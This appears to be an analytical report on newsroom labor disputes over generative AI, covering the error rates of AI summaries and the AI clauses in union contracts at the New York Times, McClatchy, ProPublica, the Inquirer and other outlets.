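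The *Roe* report shows why it isn't enough that editors have already reviewed the articles, a defense management could offer. The Times has been publishing since 1851, so its archive contains many statements that were true only at the time. It also contains mistakes that nobody has caught. If the search page had existed in April 2026, it could have repeated the false Poilievre quotation as fact for more than two weeks.

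Another possible reply is that oversight can mean checking the system rather than each answer. Editors could read a few thousand sample answers before launch, block summaries on sensitive subjects and monitor the error rate afterwards. That is a sensible way to run an automated product and might catch some errors that a hurried editor would miss. But the principles, as TheWrap quoted them, require editors to review the work itself, and under this system most answers would be published without an editor reading them.

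Management's strongest argument is that the principles don't cover a search page. CJR describes them as barring generative AI "in the newsroom" without human guidance and review, and a search page is arguably a technology product. Schatz made essentially the same argument at Politico, and an arbitrator still ruled against the company. At the Times, however, management itself decides whether the argument is good enough.

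An AI summary makes claims of its own. Someone who asks the Times whether a drug is safe and gets a four-sentence answer has received reporting from the paper, and may never open the articles behind it. Aspen Digital noted that a Munich court took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews and held the company directly liable for false claims in them. That ruling has no force in the United States, but the Times would find it harder than Google to disown a summary, because the Times also published the articles being summarized.

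A search summary is also harder to correct than an article. When the Times fixes an article, it can put a note on the page for later readers. A generated answer may never appear again in the same words, so there is no obvious place for a note, and the person who read the false version may never learn that it was wrong.

The Guild is therefore right that the test conflicted with the principles as written. Management could resolve the conflict by amending the principles to allow automated answers, with labels and regular testing. That would be more candid than treating the search page as exempt, though it would also prove the Guild's point that management controls the policy.

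### How often AI summaries are wrong

Luttrell also told Tani that "every time AI summaries have been deployed, they have made embarrassing mistakes." This is false if he meant that every summary contains such a mistake. He may have meant that every AI summary product has made some, which is plausible but less damning than it sounds.

Some of the best-known error rates are a poor guide to how often the Times's tool is wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested eight AI search tools by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. Tracing an excerpt to its source is a different task from summarizing, and the Times's tool searches only the Times.

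A BBC test from early 2025 is a closer comparison. Its journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. The assistants had access to the BBC's website and instructions to use BBC articles where possible. Nineteen percent of the answers that cited the BBC introduced a factual error. The assistants also altered or invented 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

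Later that year, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union organized a larger test of the same four assistants. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. That figure includes poor sourcing, which would be less of an issue on a page that draws on one newspaper and links to it. They found major problems with accuracy in 20% of answers, much the same as in the first test.

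Results have varied widely at news companies that used AI to summarize their own work. Bloomberg, which puts AI-written bullet points at the top of articles, corrected at least three dozen of these summaries in the first three months of 2025. It said 99% met its editorial standards. Semafor reported that between 68% and 84% of the scripts for an AI-generated podcast at The Washington Post failed the paper's standards in internal tests. The Post released the podcast anyway in December 2025.

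The two companies measured different things. A Bloomberg summary condenses one article into a few lines, while a podcast script covers several stories and has many more chances for error. The Times's answers are short, like Bloomberg's summaries, but may combine several articles, so their difficulty is probably between the two. Models have also improved a lot since these tests, and the Times's error rate in August 2026 may have been far below the BBC's 19%. Neither James nor Luttrell gave Tani a figure.

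Even a very low error rate produces mistakes if enough people use the tool. The following figures are based on a hypothetical 10,000 summaries a day, a number chosen for easy arithmetic, and on the assumption that errors are independent.

| Share of summaries with a serious error | Expected errors per day | Chance of a day with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.005% |
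| 0.01% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

At the lowest of these rates, the Times would still publish a serious error about every ten days. In this sense, Luttrell's point almost certainly holds for any popular tool, but it also holds for any newsroom, since the Times has to correct mistakes by its human journalists too. A better argument against the tool is that no editor can catch its errors before readers see them. The examples people remember are also somewhat skewed toward failures, because summary features that work well rarely make the news.

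An average error rate may still understate the risk to the paper's reputation. Tani asked what would stop a malicious person from spending all day trying to get the tool to write something stupid. Politico's staff did roughly this with their basket weavers. Someone hostile to the Times could try thousands of questions and would need only one bad answer to post online.

### Human oversight on a search page

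The oversight clause the Guild wants would probably rule out summaries that a model writes on demand. But the page also shows excerpts from text that Times editors have already approved, and AI could choose which ones to display without writing any text. An excerpt can still mislead out of context or be out of date, so the page would need to show each excerpt's date prominently.

The Times could also have editors approve answers to the most common questions and show only excerpts and links for the rest. Readers with unusual questions would then have to put the answer together from several articles.

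A contract clause could make the same distinction by requiring an editor to approve every AI-written sentence before readers see it, while letting software select text that editors have already approved. It should also cover anything published under the Times's name, whichever department built it, to avoid disputes over what counts as the newsroom. The two sides would still have to decide whether a model may shorten an excerpt.

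## Bylines, strikes and AI clauses at other newsrooms

By early 2026, NewsGuild units had ratified 58 contracts that cover AI, according to CWA. Some include terms that the Times Guild is still asking for, so they give an idea of how well those terms work in practice. The newspaper chain McClatchy is the best comparison because it introduced the same AI tool at papers with different contracts and at some with none.

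### What McClatchy's tool does to a story

McClatchy owns about 30 local papers, including the Miami Herald, The Sacramento Bee and The Kansas City Star. Early in 2026 it began rolling out a tool it calls a content scaling agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model. An editor gives the tool the web address of one or more published articles and picks up to five target audiences. The tool writes new versions of 200 to 1,500 words in the paper's house style. It can also write a bulleted summary, a script for a short video or an explainer with phrases meant to do well on Google, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*.

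On 9 April the Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words reporting that the supermarket chain Publix might retire the scales customers have used for decades to weigh themselves. Eight days later the paper published a 212-word version in bullet points, with a link to the original and an AI disclaimer at the bottom.

Other rewrites are harder to tell from a new article. Reporters at the Tacoma News Tribune found a second version of a colleague's feature about a golden retriever that rides in a motorcycle sidecar. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reported that whole paragraphs were subtly different and that the new version seemed aimed at the wider internet, while the original made clear to local readers that the dog lived in nearby Gig Harbor. The colleague's byline was also gone, according to a Northwest Labor Press article that Phillips quotes in *WHAT WE'RE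 READING*.

A McClatchy labor negotiator told the Bee's union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", CJR reported. The unions in Washington State and Idaho say McClatchy's AI, possibly a different tool, gave readers information about sales at businesses that had already closed. Both statements could be true of the same software if it accurately repeated an old article. Politico's tool probably got *Roe v. Wade* wrong in this way.

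Eric Nelson, then McClatchy's vice president of local news, explained the tool's purpose to staff in March by saying "we need more stories and we need more inventory". He also said that journalists who defied the tool would fall behind.

### Who gets the byline

McClatchy wanted reporters' names on the tool's stories. Nelson said the names would show Google "authority" at a time when changes to its search results had cut publishers' traffic. At the same March meeting, Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, said the company's general policy was to use reporters' names unless their contract gave them the right to remove their bylines. In those cases, the company would still publish the AI version, and an editor could sign it.

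The labels in the spring of 2026 therefore depended on the union contract:

| Paper | Contract at the time | Label on the tool's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Sacramento Bee | AI terms and a right to withhold bylines | "Edited by" a named editor, "story produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | Some control over bylines | "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Centre Daily Times (Pennsylvania) | No union | "Reporting by" the reporter, "Produced with AI assistance" |

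The Herald's label is the most informative of the three because it shows both that AI produced the text and whose reporting it used. The Bee's label leaves out the reporter's name, as the reporters wanted, so readers have to find the original article to learn who did the reporting.

Vetter also said that a story might not need an AI label if a reporter "substantially" reworked the tool's draft. She said reporters in Wichita and Raleigh had done this and used ordinary bylines. The Times's handbook, by contrast, requires a label if the AI use was substantial. A story that a model drafted and a person heavily revised could therefore need a label at the Times but not at McClatchy.

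The Bee's union ratified its contract, including the new byline clause, in February. The clause lets reporters withhold their names from such work if they protest in advance. They learned about the tool on 20 March, because editors had asked some of them to work on its output. A week later, 31 of the union's 35 members told management that they would withhold their names from anything it produced. On 1 April the executive editor, Chris Fusco, confirmed that the paper would not add their bylines, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*.

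Five days is very fast for a contract dispute, and the clause worked as written, but it didn't stop the Bee from publishing the stories. Withholding bylines also doesn't address a concern raised by Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and vice chair of the union, who said she didn't want to tell a trauma victim that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot.

Using the right may also put reporters at a disadvantage. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Idaho Statesman, told CJR that colleagues worried they would fall behind in page views, which their managers track, if they kept their names off AI stories.

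Papers without such a clause had to rely on company policy, which became less transparent that April. McClatchy changed the tool to stop automatically including an AI disclaimer in its Google explainers, and removed the AI guidelines from the Herald's website. The staff of the Centre Daily Times had meanwhile decided to unionize. They ratified a contract less than four months after forming their union, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract*. The contract lets them withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty.

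### The grievances over notice

*Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) explains that many NewsGuild contracts at McClatchy require the company to give notice, normally 30 days, before introducing new technology. In April, unions at the Herald, the Bee and the Star filed grievances alleging that McClatchy had introduced the tool without the notice it owed them for any "major technological change". The unions at the Statesman and at four papers in Washington also filed grievances. No ruling has become public.

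McClatchy could argue that the tool isn't a major change, because it had published AI summaries for years. That argument seems weak, because the tool writes full-length versions for different audiences and Nelson himself called it a powerful addition. The Bee's union may have an even easier case, since TheWrap describes the union's clause as requiring notice of a new generative AI tool. If that is the wording, the union doesn't need to show that the change was major.

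The unions can also cite the Politico award, though it doesn't bind McClatchy. A right to notice helps little once the tool has been running for months. An arbitrator could order McClatchy to negotiate, or perhaps to suspend the tool while it does, but the contracts don't appear to give the unions a veto. At the Charlotte Observer, union members met with newsroom leaders and established that using the tool was optional, which may help reporters there more than a ruling a year later.

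### The chatbot in Ohio

On 28 October 2026, journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, two Ohio papers owned by USA Today Co., began a 14-day byline protest that included the November election. They objected to DeeperDive, a chatbot the company had added to its papers' websites to summarize their coverage. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) reports that in an October answer, DeeperDive gave the name of the reporter covering a murder case in place of the suspect's.

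The Bee's journalists took their names off text that AI had written, while the Ohio journalists took theirs off articles they had written themselves, because the chatbot appeared on the same page. This is a greater sacrifice, and it makes sense only if readers are likely to blame the reporter for the chatbot's mistakes. The murder case suggests a worse danger, because the error there was the reporter's name itself, and removing a byline might not prevent that.

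The union says the journalists have a right to withhold their bylines for reasons of journalistic integrity. The journalists also demanded that USA Today Co. pause the chatbot and follow its own standards, which require a "human in the loop" before it publishes computer-generated content. The Times Guild's complaint about the search page is nearly identical, and in both cases the oversight rule is only a company policy.

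### The ProPublica strike

About 150 union members at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, walked out for 24 hours on 8 April 2026, the day after the Times Guild's letter. They had been negotiating a first contract since late 2023, and 92% had voted in March to authorize a strike. ProPublica was a more surprising place for an AI strike because it used little AI and had never laid anyone off.

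They wanted limits on replacing jobs with AI, protection for longer-serving staff in any layoffs, higher pay, and a rule that the company needs just cause to discipline or fire someone. Poynter (2026) reports that Mark Olalde, an environment reporter on the bargaining committee, also wanted members to be able to refuse an AI tool, without punishment, if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow them down or break the company's ethical guidelines.

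That demand has a practical purpose. Under an ordinary policy, a reporter who distrusts a tool can check its output carefully but may still have to use it. The right to refuse would let the person who has to check the work turn down a tool if they judge that checking takes longer than doing the work by hand. The drawback for management is that almost any new tool slows people down at first.

ProPublica's management gave much the same reason as the Times for keeping AI guarantees out of the contract. A spokesperson said the company didn't want to "make promises we can't responsibly keep". In March, it had published AI principles that bar AI-generated photos, video and audio and promise that staff will review any content that uses AI. TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations* reported that the union filed a charge with the labor board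 two days before the strike, alleging that ProPublica had imposed the policy without bargaining. The company said it had sent the principles to the bargaining committee, which "offered no meaningful edits". Olalde said the union had no real chance to change them.

ProPublica and its union agreed on a four-year contract at the end of July. The NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition* lists raises of 13% to 24%, just cause protections, and two AI terms. ProPublica must maintain an AI policy that includes a commitment to transparency and human involvement, and it must set up a technology committee that includes union members. The list does not mention a ban on AI layoffs or a right to refuse AI tools.

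Management had told CJR in April that it didn't see a contract as useful for "any explicit guarantees", so the union gained something. But the company gave up little, because it already had such a policy. It apparently can't abolish the policy or drop the required commitments while the contract lasts, but it can probably rewrite most of the details. A similar arrangement might appeal to the Times, because management would keep control of the wording. It would suit the Guild much less, unless the contract specified the commitments precisely enough for an arbitrator to enforce them.

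### AI terms in four contracts from 2026

The newest agreement is also the hardest to judge, because neither side has made its AI clauses public. On 7 December, Reuters reached a tentative three-year deal with its union, which represents nearly 300 workers and had authorized a strike in November. Members were due to vote on it the next day. In its announcement, the union promised "new guardrails on AI", according to Lindsay (2026), in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*.

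More is known about the contract at The Philadelphia Inquirer, where union members voted 156 to 4 for a three-year deal that took effect on 2 October. *Philadelphia Inquirer employees secure new union contract with raises and AI protections* (Perez-Castells, 2026) describes its AI terms in some detail. The other useful comparison is a joint contract at McClatchy's four Washington papers and the Idaho Statesman, which staff ratified in June after a one-day strike in May.

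| What the terms bind | Sacramento Bee | McClatchy in Washington and Idaho | Philadelphia Inquirer | ProPublica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Advance notice of new AI tools | Advance notice of new technology, at least under the old contract | Monthly committee | Committee |
| Oversight | None reported | Human review before publication | Union staff create or verify AI-generated content | Human involvement in implementing AI tools |
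| Bylines | May withhold in advance | None reported | May remove from AI-generated content | None reported |
| Layoffs | AI may not "directly" lead to them | AI may not replace staff | None reported | No AI term, but 14 months of recall rights |
| Pay | None reported | AI may not reduce pay or hours | None reported | None reported |

These entries are mostly summaries by unions and reporters, but an arbitrator would decide a grievance on the full contract text. "None reported" may only mean that nobody thought the term worth announcing.

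### Oversight and how to get around it

In the Washington and Idaho negotiations, the union's draft required human direction and editorial review for content "created by Generative AI." In January, McClatchy proposed changing this to content "substantially created" by AI. That would have been a large loophole for this tool, because its output starts from a reporter's article. McClatchy could have argued that a person had substantially created the text, even if no one had read the new version.

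Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) reports that the contract bars McClatchy from publishing anything generated by AI without human review. McClatchy must also tell readers about AI use and can't impersonate journalists. It can't make members rely on AI as a source of fact or discipline them for a chatbot's mistakes. Kristine Sherred, who chairs the Washington unit, considers these the best AI terms at any unionized McClatchy paper.

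The rule on discipline addresses one of the Times Guild's complaints, that the company puts the burden of AI on writers and editors. But it may not protect a reporter who chose to use a chatbot and published its false quotation, as Stevis-Gridneff did at the Times. McClatchy could argue that it was punishing the reporter's failure to check the quotation, not the chatbot's mistake.

No known ruling has tested the new oversight clause. McClatchy could technically comply by having someone approve the tool's stories very quickly. Reading the 212-word Publix summary takes about a minute, but comparing it with the original might take five more. If a clause requires "review" without mentioning that comparison, the company can schedule only enough time to read the summary.

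The contract is stricter about who reviews the work if AI is doing union members' jobs. The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026) says this requires direct oversight from union journalists, so a manager's approval wouldn't be enough. The Inquirer's contract also requires union staff to be involved, but Perez-Castells describes their role as "creating or otherwise verifying" the content. If the Inquirer's contract itself uses "or", an employee who writes the prompt has arguably helped to create the article, and nobody else has to verify it.

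ProPublica's term is the easiest to satisfy, because a person can be involved in implementing a tool by choosing it, setting it up and training the staff, without reading anything it produces. In its own policy, ProPublica promises review before publication, but it isn't clear that the contract requires the company to keep that promise.

The Inquirer's byline right covers "AI generated" content, while the paper's new committee will discuss both "AI-generated and AI-assisted" content. If the contract distinguishes the two terms throughout, a reporter may be unable to remove a byline from an article that an editor partly rewrote with AI. The Centre Daily Times's right avoids this problem because it covers AI-assisted stories.

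Some unions settled for notice of AI changes without oversight of them. Workers at three small papers in Skagit County, Washington, ratified a contract in September that requires the owner to announce any change to its AI rules and, if the union asks, negotiate over the effects. Fletcher (2026) points out in *Skagit News Workers settle for deal* that the company can still make the change. The union could ask for training or extra time to check AI output, but it couldn't insist on keeping the old rule.

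### The McClatchy layoffs

On 10 September, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized workers at 17 publications, about 40% of its NewsGuild members, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The layoffs were the first serious test of the layoff clauses, less than three months after the Washington and Idaho papers ratified theirs.

Those papers did little better than the rest of the chain. The Statesman lost ten of its 22 union members and the Washington papers lost seven of about 31, roughly a third altogether. The difference from 40% is too small to credit to the contract, and the Statesman alone lost 45%.

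McClatchy has not attributed the cuts to AI. The Bee's contract bars only layoffs that result "directly" from AI, and Lange told Columbia Journalism Review (*McClatchy's post-layoff future*) that the word leaves a lot of wiggle room. For example, McClatchy could cut reporters in September as part of a change in strategy and use the tool to fill the gaps in November, and the union would struggle to prove that AI directly caused the layoffs.

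The Idaho clause should be easier to enforce because it covers the work as well as the reason for the layoff. If the tool starts producing the kind of article that a laid-off reporter used to write, the union can point to the articles without having to prove what executives were thinking. Clark, who lost his job at the Statesman in the cuts, said the union would go to arbitration very quickly if that happened.

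McClatchy has two ways around even this clause. It could argue that the tool's summaries are a new product that no reporter used to write, so they replace nobody's work. Or it could stop covering a subject, since a ban on replacement doesn't require an owner to keep paying for coverage. Tacoma lost its city hall reporter, and if the News Tribune publishes nothing about city hall, AI has not replaced anyone.

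McClatchy told the Idaho union that an inability to pay wages was not behind the layoffs, Mills Rodrigo reports. This is weak evidence that the company had another motive, such as AI. Under US labor law, an employer that claims in bargaining that it can't afford to pay may have to open its books to the union, so lawyers usually advise against making that claim.

ProPublica's recall list gives anyone laid off priority for job openings for 14 months, whether the cause was AI, a budget cut or a bad quarter, so the union won't have to prove what caused the layoffs to use it. The list doesn't prevent layoffs, and it is worthless if the company never fills the jobs again.

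Layoff clauses can also leave out whole occupations. In contract talks, The Seattle Times agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. Its union picketed on 30 September because this left copy editors and photographers unprotected, according to Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*. The New York Times's art-production cuts in 2024 affected similar jobs.

### Pay

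Few of these contracts include financial terms about AI. The Washington and Idaho contract bars McClatchy from using AI to cut pay or hours. It also bans mandatory production quotas in performance reviews. Without that ban, a company with a tool that can write stories in seconds could leave salaries alone and expect each reporter to produce twice as much.

Politico's union has a more direct term, which provides higher severance pay if a layoff is related to AI, the Reuters Institute reported. The union had seen no such layoffs by the spring of 2026. The term gives the company a financial reason to attribute a layoff to something other than AI, and the union would again have to prove the cause.

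The Times Guild's demand for a share of AI licensing revenue has no counterpart in the published summaries of these contracts.
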